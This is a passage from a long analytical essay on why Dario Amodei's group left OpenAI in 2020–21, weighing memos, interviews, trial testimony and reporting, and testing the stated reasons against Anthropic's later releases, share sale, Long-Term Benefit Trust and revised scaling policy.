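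He also did not say how he had learned of them. He should have been well placed to know, since in 2020 he sat on the board and set the research direction with Amodei. But he wrote the memo three years later, took most of its supporting screenshots from Murati, and did not check her information with the other people involved. His testimony is good evidence that at least one of OpenAI's leaders believed Amodei was trying to take over research, but weaker evidence of what Amodei demanded.

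Big Technology reports that some others at OpenAI suspected Amodei of using safety to gain control of the whole company. An episode in November 2023 gives this suspicion some support. Sutskever testified that, on the weekend after the board dismissed Altman, the directors talked with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. The Information noted that the deal could have put Dario in charge of OpenAI.

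Sutskever did not know which side had proposed the merger. He recalled that Anthropic was excited about it but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Amodei was evidently willing to consider running OpenAI once Altman and Brockman were gone, but someone who had left because he thought the wrong people were in charge of a dangerous technology would have been willing too.

None of the terms reported for 2020 concerns the API. Amodei is not known to have asked Altman to close it, tighten its rules or hold back the next model. He probably would have made such a request if the launch had been his only serious complaint, so a better policy on GPT-3 apparently would not have kept him.

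However, the terms do not show that the launch was unimportant to Amodei. By late 2020 the API had been open for about six months and Microsoft had its own copy of GPT-3, so there was little left to prevent. Someone who had lost the argument over the launch might well ask for more power over later decisions instead of trying to reverse that one. His demand to report to the board fits this explanation, but it fits personal ambition equally well. The leadership conflict better explains his demand about Brockman.

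Amodei may also have set terms that he expected Altman to refuse. If he had already decided to found a company with his friends, he had little reason to offer ones Altman would accept. The terms were his alone, and no comparable demands from Clark, Brown, Kaplan or the others have become public. They may have had different reasons for leaving.

### The memo on two kinds of company

During his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo dividing AI companies into two types. Hagey and Jin report that he counted OpenAI as a "market" company, one that expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company would do safety research and work on the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

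In economics, a public good is something that many people can benefit from without paying for it or leaving less for others. Safety research can be a public good. If one developer publishes a way to make models more honest, its rivals can use the method for free. The developer bears the cost but receives only part of the benefit, so a company guided only by sales will tend to do too little safety research.

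It is unclear whether the 75% referred to staff, money, computing power or something else. A company could put three-quarters of its researchers on safety and still spend most of its budget on training a product. The figure is better evidence of Amodei's priorities than of a detailed plan. But he was not opposed to selling AI, since he wanted a quarter of the ideal company to do so.

Big Technology describes a memo on "M" and "P" companies, presumably the same one. It reports that some colleagues found his long documents inspiring, while others found them heavy-handed and a way of staking a claim. He wrote this one when he was about to leave and wanted people to join him, so it could have served as a recruiting pitch.

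Even so, the memo supports the safety-prioritization argument better than Amodei's terms for staying do, because the memo was about what an AI company should be for and the terms he gave Altman were about who held power. He does not seem to have made the 75 to 25 mix a condition of staying. Altman could hardly have accepted it anyway, since he had a new product to sell and a large investor to satisfy.

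### A friendly announcement

Amodei's colleagues learned of his departure at a staff meeting in December. OpenAI (2020) made it public on 29 December, writing that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. The group had told the company that the project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research".

This broadly matches the memo. But "less" and "more" could describe a laboratory with no products or one slightly less commercial than OpenAI, and "probably" allowed for the group to change its mind. OpenAI also had reason to prefer this description, since a research project sounds less threatening to customers and investors than a competitor.

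Nothing in the announcement suggested a quarrel. Altman looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". Amodei had thanked him at the staff meeting and told his coworkers that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. Companies and departing executives usually say such things, so these remarks are weak evidence of why he left.

The announcement also said OpenAI was reorganizing to integrate research, product and safety. It put Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, citing her leadership of the API launch. Altman called making AI safer "a key part of Mira's new role", and she planned to put the models into products partly to learn how to deploy them safely. Amodei had just argued that an AI company should devote most of its effort to work the market would not pay for, but OpenAI was placing that work under the executive who had brought GPT-3 to market.

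### Who went and who stayed

The departures continued into February 2021. In an online discussion titled *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, people interested in AI safety pieced together the names from Twitter, LinkedIn and one another. They missed Kaplan, who brings the total to thirteen.

| Person | Author of the GPT-3 paper? | Went to |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei | No | Anthropic |
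| Amanda Askell | Yes | Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Yes | Anthropic |
| Jack Clark | Yes | Anthropic |
| Tom Henighan | Yes | Anthropic |
| Nicholas Joseph | No | Anthropic |
| Jared Kaplan | Yes | Anthropic |
| Benjamin Mann | Yes | Anthropic |
| Sam McCandlish | Yes | Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | No | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | No | Alignment Research Center |
| Jacob Jackson | No | Same Energy, an image search engine |

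The list helps reconcile the published head counts. OpenAI's "handful" dates from December, before some of the group had left. The eleven people on the list who went to Anthropic match the number in AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), although the article counted the siblings and "at least nine" others. Hagey and Jin write that the siblings and "nearly a dozen" other employees left OpenAI, which would fit all thirteen people on the list if they included those who went elsewhere. Big Technology's figure of 15 to 20 is for Anthropic's early staff, some of whom may not have come from OpenAI.

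Eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors joined Anthropic at or near the start, six of them as founders (some lists of founders omit Mann). They included Amodei, who had designed and led the research, and the first two authors, Brown and Mann. OpenAI lost much of the project's leadership but kept most of the people who had worked on it, including Radford and Sutskever. It also kept the model and its supply of computing power from Microsoft.

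Not everyone who left that winter was protesting. Christiano, who had managed the team working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), left at the end of January and founded a small nonprofit for theoretical research. He said he mainly wanted to return to conceptual work and did not think OpenAI was the best place for it. He would probably have left sooner if Irving's move to DeepMind had not put him in charge of the team. When asked why so many others had left at about the same time, he was reluctant to speak for them.

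Outsiders drew their own conclusions. One participant in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wrote that the loss of Amodei, Olah and Clark made him think OpenAI was more likely to increase the risks from AI. Another wondered what alignment research the company had left. A third replied that Jan Leike had recently joined to lead the alignment team. (Leike later moved to Anthropic as well.)

There does not seem to be a public list of the safety staff who stayed, but some names are known. Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on the ethics and policy sections of the GPT-3 paper, stayed and helped write OpenAI's 2022 account of how customers had misused the model. Joshua Achiam, a researcher who had objected to haste long before GPT-3, also stayed. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Achiam testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that he had told Musk his rush toward AGI was unsafe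 and "reckless", and that Musk had called him a jackass in return. Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a joke trophy engraved "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

People who worried about AI could therefore disagree about whether to stay at OpenAI. Those who stayed might have thought the launch acceptable, or disliked it but hoped to do more good from inside. The safety group also soon gained new members. According to *Gods and Demons*, online forums for people worried about AI encouraged them to take jobs at the main laboratories, especially those that seemed most in need of watching, which brought recruits to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

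### The first $124 million

The new company began over Zoom during the pandemic, and its staff later met for weekly lunches in a San Francisco park, bringing their own chairs. According to Big Technology, they chose the name in early 2021 from a spreadsheet that also included Aligned AI, Sloth and Sponge. "Anthropic" suggested a concern with human beings, and the web address was available.

Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president. It described itself as a safety and research company and said it would use the money to develop large AI systems that people could steer and understand. It listed GPT-3 among its team's past research, along with the scaling laws and earlier work on safety. The founders thus presented GPT-3 as a credential, despite any objections they had to how OpenAI released it.

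Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the investment. The other named investors were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Moskovitz and his wife were also the main funders of Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy. By the estimates in *Gods and Demons*, funding for AI safety research linked to effective altruism had averaged less than $50 million a year over the previous seven years. Anthropic raised more than twice that annual average in one round. Few other groups of researchers could have financed an expensive new laboratory from people who already shared their worries.

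Much like the memo, Amodei's launch statement gave priority to research without ruling out products. In the statement, quoted in MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021), Amodei said Anthropic would build more capable and reliable systems, "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people". The company expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term".

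Schmidt remembers much the same plan. He told Big Technology that Amodei had promised to lead a very small company and that he had expected "a very interesting research lab". Amodei told Kahn (2025) that the founders "didn't have any idea about how we would make money". Both men spoke after Anthropic had become a large business, and Amodei had reason to portray its success as an accident. But their recollections fit what Amodei and OpenAI wrote at the time.

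At 2020 prices, $124 million would have paid for a few models like GPT-3, but probably not for one trained with ten times the computation. If the founders were right about how fast costs would rise, they would soon need to raise much more money to carry out their plan.

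## What those involved say caused the split

In November 2024, Lex Fridman asked Dario Amodei on his podcast why he had left OpenAI. In *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei complained of "a bunch of misinformation" and rejected the two most common explanations. He denied that his group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal, although he said people had argued a lot about how to do it. He also denied that the group left because it disliked commercialization. The group had built GPT-3, the model that OpenAI sold, and Amodei said he "was involved in commercialization" himself.

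He said the disagreement was about "how do you do it". He wanted a company whose approach to powerful AI was "cautious, straightforward, honest", and which treated safety as more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He did not name anyone who had treated safety as a recruiting tool. He said that arguing with people you work for when you think they are wrong, or even dishonest, is unproductive, whether or not you are right. He thought you should instead leave with people you trust and try your own approach, which other companies will copy if it attracts staff and customers.

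Neither denial rules out that Amodei objected to when and how OpenAI sold GPT-3. He could have done so without opposing all sales or leaving because of them. He also had a reason to reject the usual story. By 2024, Anthropic was selling its own models and had taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. If he had said he left OpenAI over a product and a large investor, he would have had to explain why Anthropic had both.

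### How Amodei's answer changed

Sixteen months earlier, in July 2023, Amodei hardly criticized OpenAI when Jeremy Kahn asked him the same question at a conference. Fortune printed his answer in *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Amodei described a group that believed more strongly than most of its colleagues that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give a model good values. "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together," he said. Fortune's editors still introduced this as an account of his "concerns with OpenAI".

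Sutskever and Amodei both believed in larger models, and Amodei told Fridman that Sutskever had helped convince him, so that belief cannot explain the split. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Amodei said that OpenAI's leaders had generally accepted the case for scaling but disagreed with his group about what followed from it. His group thought that if AI was going to matter so much, developers had to make it predictable and think hard about how people and governments would use it. He said they "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously", but declined to go into the reasons.

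Later that year he made the complaint more personal. "The leaders of a company, they have to be trustworthy people," he told Big Technology. He said that anyone who works for a person with insincere motives is "just contributing to something bad", no matter how much they advance the company's technology.

Amodei gave the most critical account in June 2026, in Emily Chang's Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave", and that people at Anthropic disagreed with him too. He said it became hard to stay when he felt that the people he worked with were not honest, did not hold the values they professed, and showed "disturbing patterns of behavior". Bloomberg had cut that last phrase from the shorter version it broadcast a week earlier, *Inside Anthropic, the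 $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026).

In 2023 Amodei spoke of trust among the people who left, but by 2026 he was accusing the people they had left behind of being untrustworthy. The two companies were openly hostile by then, but the accusation did not originate in that hostility. In 2020 he had complained about Altman to directors and refused to stay unless he could report to the board and avoid working with Brockman. His 2026 answer fits that behavior better than his polite 2023 answer does.

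It is also slightly inconvenient for Anthropic, which presents itself as the company that left OpenAI over safety. That makes the admission that safety disagreements were not enough more believable. (The attack on a rival's honesty is not inconvenient at all.)

But a cause can matter without being enough on its own. A researcher who loses an argument about testing, for example, may leave only if she also thinks her boss was pretending to listen. Amodei's distrust of OpenAI's leaders was also partly about safety, since he doubted that they meant what they said about it.

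### What he reportedly thought at the time

In September 2026, Kevin Roose published an article on the split in The Atlantic, drawing on more than 150 interviews for a forthcoming book. According to a summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Amodei regarded Altman as a two-faced manipulator and Brockman as reckless and power-hungry. Someone who talked with Amodei at the time said Amodei considered OpenAI a farce run by people without integrity. This person thought Altman would do something else crazy within a day unless Amodei lost his temper.

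Roose also reports that Amodei disliked the decision to commercialize OpenAI because he thought it betrayed the founding promise about financial return. This is hard to reconcile with what Amodei told Fridman. He may have disliked commercialization but left for other reasons, which would make his denial true but incomplete. The memo he wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI, in which he wanted an AI company to be one-quarter market business, suggests that he objected to how far OpenAI was taking commercialization. Or Roose's sources may have simplified his views. Amodei's denial does not prove that he was comfortable with the company's commercial turn.

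One episode in Roose's article links GPT-3 directly to the loss of trust. During the private test, Amodei asked Altman for a list of the customers OpenAI had approved, and Altman sent one. Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

Altman may have innocently sent an old version of the customer list, since OpenAI was adding customers quickly. But Amodei, who had led the work on the model, apparently could not find out from Altman who was using it. If he was already worried about misuse, he could not judge the risk without that information. The list would have been a small matter between colleagues who trusted each other, but Amodei was by then keeping a record of occasions when he thought Altman had misled him.

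The best evidence that his moral objections were sincere dates from December 2017, when he had no competing company to promote. He wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives, warning that the plan to sell AGI to governments would worsen an arms race, might lead to atrocities and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had never considered selling AGI to any country.

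### What the other founders say

Daniela Amodei gives a gentler account than her brother. When a Stanford student asked her in 2026 why the group had left, she said, "We're running towards something, versus running away from something." She had evidently given much the same answer many times before. She said that the founders wanted a company with safety and responsibility at the forefront, and that it had felt easier to build one from scratch (McDowell, 2026).

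Daniela Amodei said that the founders had expected to be "a commercial entity" and had looked for a legal form that would let them do business responsibly. This supports her brother Dario's denial that they left to avoid commercial work. But she was speaking as president of a very large business, and in 2020 the departing group had told OpenAI that their project would probably focus less on products and more on research.

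The water is a better clue than the slogan, because people who were only running towards something would have little reason to find the question awkward. Her answer explains what the founders wanted to build but leaves out the quarrels she had taken part in, including the one over Brockman's review of her.

Jack Clark emphasizes safety. He told Big Technology that Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work", and that anyone who expects AI to become as smart as a person will naturally worry about its dangers. He also recalled that the group spent half its time trying to persuade colleagues. His account makes the departure sound like the end of a long and tiring argument.

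The founders' agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent accounts would be. According to Daniela, she and Dario had managed the other five founders at OpenAI, and most had reported to both of them. Several founders had also been friends or roommates for years. The other five could judge OpenAI's approach to safety for themselves, but they may have learned much of what they knew about the executives' private fights from the Amodeis.

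### What those who stayed say

Altman has mostly disputed particular incidents rather than offering his own explanation of the split. His public farewell in December 2020 was warm. According to the 龙 summary, however, OpenAI disconnected all seven founders from their last staff meeting just after Clark typed that he loved everyone. The company also revoked their email and locked their laptops remotely. Many companies do this when staff leave for a competitor, so it does not prove malice, but the farewell is a poor guide to how the two sides were getting on.

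In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson answered Amodei's criticism in Big Technology by saying that the benefits of AI should not be reserved for people who consider it "too risky for anyone but themselves" to build. Some people at OpenAI had similarly suspected Amodei of using safety to gain control. The spokesperson added that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had become standard in the industry, "including at Anthropic". Even if true, this does not explain why people objected to those decisions in 2020.

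Hagey and Jin report that Brockman traces the difference to the 2016 argument in the group house about whom to tell first. This explanation flatters him because it presents OpenAI as the more open company and leaves out the layoffs, the plan to sell AGI and Amodei's refusal to work with him.

Mira Murati gained from Amodei's departure, because she took charge of research after he left. But her video testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 supports part of Amodei's complaint. She said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Her complaint was about how Altman had treated her, not about the events of 2020.

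Altman's honesty became a main theme of the trial. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. Parameter reported that Altman replied, "I believe so," then changed his answer to yes. Molo then raised accusations against him by former associates, including Amodei. Asked whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's side also relied on testimony from Sutskever and the former director Helen Toner.

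None of this is much evidence of why the group left. Molo wanted jurors to disbelieve Altman, so an accusation from Amodei was useful whatever had prompted it. The jury did not have to decide who was right in 2020, so OpenAI's victory does not vindicate Altman on that point.

### How the press came to blame Microsoft

On the day Anthropic launched, the Financial Times reported that the split followed "differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft's investment, citing "two people familiar with the split" (Waters and Kruppa, 2021, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*). The researcher Andy Matuschak recorded the article's key sentence in his notes (Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*).

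The two sources said that people had disagreed about OpenAI's direction and that the disagreement came after the deal. They did not say that the deal itself drove anyone out. But outsiders could easily conclude that it had, especially since they could see OpenAI selling a powerful model through its API a few months before the people who built it resigned. By 2022, Shevlane had already found onlookers citing the API as the reason for the departures.

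Later articles often mention the cause only briefly, as background to another story. In *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, an article about Anthropic's own commercial pressures, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that Amodei left "partly because he thought it wasn't focusing enough on safety". This is a fair summary of his interviews but adds no new evidence.

Reporters have also drawn different causes from the same interview. After Amodei spoke to Chang, Business Today (2026) attributed his exit to concerns about safety and governance. Miller (2026), in *Dario Amodei Reveals Trust Issues Behind Departure from OpenAI*, attributed it to lost trust in Altman "rather than the previously cited safety disagreements". Amodei had actually said that he had both problems and that the second was decisive. (Miller also has him joining OpenAI in 2015, a year too early.)

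Only a few publications have done substantial original reporting on the split, chiefly Hao's book, the Wall Street Journal, The New Yorker and The Atlantic. They may rely on many of the same people, so agreement among them should not count as four independent confirmations.

### Hao's reading

Hao treats the split as a conflict over both safety and power. In *Gods and Demons*, she writes that beliefs about AI safety played "a critical role", but adds that Anthropic later used the contrast to present itself as principled and OpenAI as reckless. She also thinks the camps had more in common than they admitted. She describes both as "preaching from the same bible" because they regarded AGI as nearly inevitable and thought their own people should control it.

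Hao has no obvious stake in either company, and her interpretation explains facts that the founders leave out of their interviews, such as Amodei's demand for a new reporting line. But her book is an argument about the concentration of power in AI, so she may be inclined to see a struggle for control.

The main explanations compare as follows.

| Speaker | Date | Cause named | Firsthand? | Interest |
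|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed people, in the Financial Times | May 2021 | Differences over direction after the Microsoft deal | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dario Amodei | July 2023 | Shared belief in scaling and safety; trust within the group | Yes | Runs a rival |
| Dario Amodei | November 2024 | How to develop powerful AI; not Microsoft or commercialization | Yes | Rival now selling models and backed by large companies |
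| Dario Amodei | 2025 | Leaders not serious about risk; need for sincere leaders | Yes | Same |
| Jack Clark | 2025 | Concern about safety; constant arguments | Yes | Anthropic founder |
| OpenAI spokesperson | 2025 | Implies that the group trusted only itself with AI | Unknown | Defending OpenAI |
| Ilya Sutskever | October 2025 | Amodei's wish to run research | Partly | Former OpenAI leader whose authority was at stake |
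| Brockman, as reported by Hagey and Jin | 2026 | Different views on informing the public | Yes, but reported by others | OpenAI president and shareholder |
| Daniela Amodei | 2026 | Wish to build a responsible company | Yes | Anthropic founder |
| Dario Amodei | June 2026 | Distrust, on top of safety disagreements | Yes | Rival preparing to sell shares |
| Karen Hao | 2025 | Safety, Altman's conduct and control | No | Author critical of both companies |
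| Keach Hagey and Berber Jin | March 2026 | Safety, power and credit | No | Journalists |
| Kevin Roose | September 2026 | Distrust, commercialization and infighting | No | Journalist writing a book |

### What may have bent the accounts

People on both sides could lose a great deal of money if the public decided that they had behaved badly in 2020. Anthropic's seven founders were splitting about $200 billion almost evenly, according to an October 2026 headline in Fortune. Fortune also reported that Anthropic listed Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks for investors. Brockman testified that his share of OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

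The story of the split is also part of Anthropic's marketing. Hagey and Jin report that Anthropic staff call the company's brand strategy the "healthy alternative", and that Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. An origin story about honest people leaving dishonest ones suits that strategy. OpenAI has an incentive to make the departures look like a failed bid for control.

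In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees supported Musk's case in a court filing. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees. Markov was not among the thirteen people known to have left in the winter of 2020 to 2021, so his statement is evidence about Altman's reputation among former staff, not about why Amodei's group resigned. Lawsuits also encourage people to make stronger claims.

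An agreement may have kept people quiet in the early years. 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another Chinese summary of Roose's article, lists the topics of the exit negotiations, which the departing group called "The Divorce": how many employees the group could take, how long each side would avoid recruiting from the other, who could keep research materials, and whether either side could disparage the other in public. The outcome is not public. A promise not to disparage would help explain Amodei's mild answer in 2023, but so would ordinary tact. Any such promise had evidently stopped restraining him by 2026.

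Amodei's memory is also a problem, because he gave all of his interviews at least two and a half years after he left. He gave all but the first after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candor, which would tempt anyone to reinterpret earlier quarrels. The 2017 email and Amodei's notes on the Microsoft negotiations therefore deserve more weight than his interviews, as long as he wrote the notes at the time.

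### Where opponents agree

Amodei and OpenAI agree that they did not split over whether to sell AI. Amodei says he helped commercialize GPT-3 and left because of how OpenAI went about it. OpenAI says Anthropic now makes the same kinds of deals and releases. Each has an interest in playing down the commercial dispute, Amodei to avoid looking hypocritical and OpenAI to avoid looking greedy, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if it went against either's interest. It still rules out the simplest explanation, that Amodei's group objected to products on principle.

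They also agree that the split was partly about control. Sutskever thought Amodei was trying to take over research. Amodei told Big Technology that many of the company's decisions "are not things that you control just by training the models". He wanted more influence over those decisions than he had. His critics attribute this to ambition, while he says he could not trust the people in charge.

The two sides disagree most about whether that distrust was justified. Murati and Sutskever, neither of whom joined Anthropic, also accused Altman of dishonesty, and former directors testified that the board removed him in 2023 for a pattern of behavior involving honesty and candor. Their evidence makes Amodei's complaint more plausible, but most of them were describing later years, and they cannot confirm what Altman told Amodei about GPT-3's customers or the terms of the Microsoft deal.

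## Whether Anthropic's later conduct fits the stated reasons

Since 2021, the people who left OpenAI have run a company of their own, and their choices there are a check on what they say about 2020. The explanations for the split predict different things:

- If the group opposed selling AI, Anthropic should have few products.
- If it objected to how OpenAI released GPT-3, Anthropic should sell its models but release them later and with more safeguards.
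- If it objected to how OpenAI made decisions, Anthropic should have a legal structure that lets somebody overrule the chief executive.
- If its leaders wanted control, they should have kept it.

Several of these can be true at once, since a founder may sincerely want a check on his power and still prefer a weak one.

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in the spring of 2022 but did not release it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it had chosen to use Claude for safety research first and was wary of demonstrating new abilities because that could speed up the whole field. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic opened Claude to customers through an API the following March. By then, it said, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

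This is close to what Amodei had wanted for GPT-3. His new company built a strong model, kept it internal and studied it before selling it. The wait lasted almost a year, whereas OpenAI had opened its API about five months after setting up the internal version. Anthropic eventually released Claude through an API, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, so the founders evidently had no objection to an API as such.

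The delay is good but not conclusive evidence. A company with a few dozen employees would have needed some time to build a product, and Anthropic published its explanation just as it began selling. OpenAI also held back GPT-4 for about seven months after it finished training in August 2022, so a long period of testing no longer distinguished the two companies. Anthropic's worry about provoking its rivals was more distinctive, but it became a much weaker reason to wait once ChatGPT had started the race.

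Anthropic has since held models back. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei defended the company's record in October 2026 by noting that it had delayed the release of a later model, Mythos, by four months and had turned away customers controlled by China.

### From a research lab to a record share sale

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion that July, Big Technology reported. It reached about $9 billion at the end of the year and $47 billion in May 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it was about $81 billion, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That was almost sixty times the figure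 nineteen months earlier. In November Anthropic went public and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

These figures show that the founders had no lasting objection in principle to selling AI, and they fit Amodei's claim that he did not object to commercialization. They fit his 2020 memo less well, because it planned for a company that would be one-quarter market business, and Anthropic's sales have become some of the fastest-growing in any industry.

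Amodei has acknowledged the effect of this growth, saying on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He added that Anthropic made things harder for itself by doing more on safety than its competitors. He had previously said that the company would "lose and stop existing" if it sat on the sidelines. Altman had used much the same argument in 2020 to defend the Microsoft deal to Musk.

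The pressure is unlikely to ease soon. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. These commitments give Anthropic a strong reason to release each new model quickly, whatever its founders believed in 2020.

OpenAI postponed its own share sale. Altman called listing in 2026 unwise because the work on safety was unfinished, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026). People familiar with Anthropic's thinking told reporters that a listing suited its safety commitments because public companies must disclose more. They had an interest in making that argument, but it has some merit, since much of what outsiders know about who controls Anthropic comes from its filings for the share sale.

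### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the share sale, explains that its directors must therefore balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors may put safety ahead of profit under this requirement, but it does not specify when they should.

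The more unusual part is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had advised Anthropic on the arrangement as its outside lawyers, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a way to give experts the power, over time, to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic has written that the documents for its 2021 investment round included a first version, then called a committee.

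A chief executive who answers to such a board is in roughly the position Amodei wanted for Altman when he asked to report to OpenAI's directors. Anthropic also seems to have addressed an old complaint about the power of big partners. Microsoft's 2019 deal let it block an OpenAI merger, but Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes except where the law requires them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Both companies may have other influence through private contracts, and Anthropic depends on outside suppliers for computing power much as OpenAI did.

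Anthropic does not appear to have copied the merge-and-assist clause, which is odd because Amodei put it first on his list of demands in 2019.

### Who controls the board in practice

When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now formed a majority. That did not last. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had elected each director as of early October:

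| Elected by | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Voting preferred shareholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

The seat had been vacant since May, when Jay Kreps resigned. That left three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders, and in a tie the chief executive has the deciding vote unless he has a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, the Trust's directors could not outvote Amodei if the other two shareholder directors sided with him. The Trust could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

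Critics had already complained that the Trust was slow to use its powers, and that Anthropic's leaders probably influenced whom it chose. An employee replied that it was reasonable to spend a few months finding the right person. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because, as loops noted in October, neither the agreement that governs the Trust nor a second one that may restrict its choices was public.

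The share sale gave the founders new voting power. Seven of them own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the seven cannot agree, the share follows the votes of the public shareholders, and that it disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. Ben Mann, listed second on the GPT-3 paper, is not among the seven. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying it is "still fair" to call him a cofounder.

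Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of his or her stake. The special share pays nothing, and its owners would keep their control even after giving away 98% of their stock. Greed is a poor explanation of the arrangement, since the founders deliberately kept control while promising to give away most of the money.

It is unclear how much the Trust can restrain them. It elects most of the board and has no expiry date. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave. He also thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.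 Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who left OpenAI in the same winter as Amodei's group, was one of the first trustees but has since stepped down.

Both predictions about power therefore came true. Anthropic built a check on its leaders that OpenAI lacked, and the leaders kept a great deal of control. OpenAI's board also had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive, but when it did so in 2023, he returned within five days. Nobody has yet tested Anthropic's Trust in this way.

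Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Amodei of thinking AI is "so scary that only they should do it". Amodei told Big Technology that this was "the most outrageous lie" he had ever heard, and that he wanted other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices. Huang was angry about limits on chip sales to China, which Amodei supported and which cost Nvidia money. Amodei could also want control of his own company without wanting it to be the only one developing AI.

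### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more dangerous. The company promised to stop training more powerful models if those safeguards were not ready in time. The commitment was unusually firm because it did not depend on what competitors did.

In February 2026, the month of Amodei's remarks about commercial pressure, Anthropic dropped it. The third version of the policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued.

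Kaplan's argument may be right, since a pause by one laboratory could let a less careful one take the lead. But the same argument applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. It is also awkward for Amodei, who was very angry when Microsoft's veto weakened the merge-and-assist clause. Like that clause, Anthropic's promise would have required the company to stop competing in some circumstances, and each company weakened its commitment when competing became expensive.

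The main difference is that Anthropic published its change and gave a reason, whereas Amodei says he discovered Microsoft's veto in a contract. This difference fits his later claim that dishonesty bothered him more than disagreement over safety.

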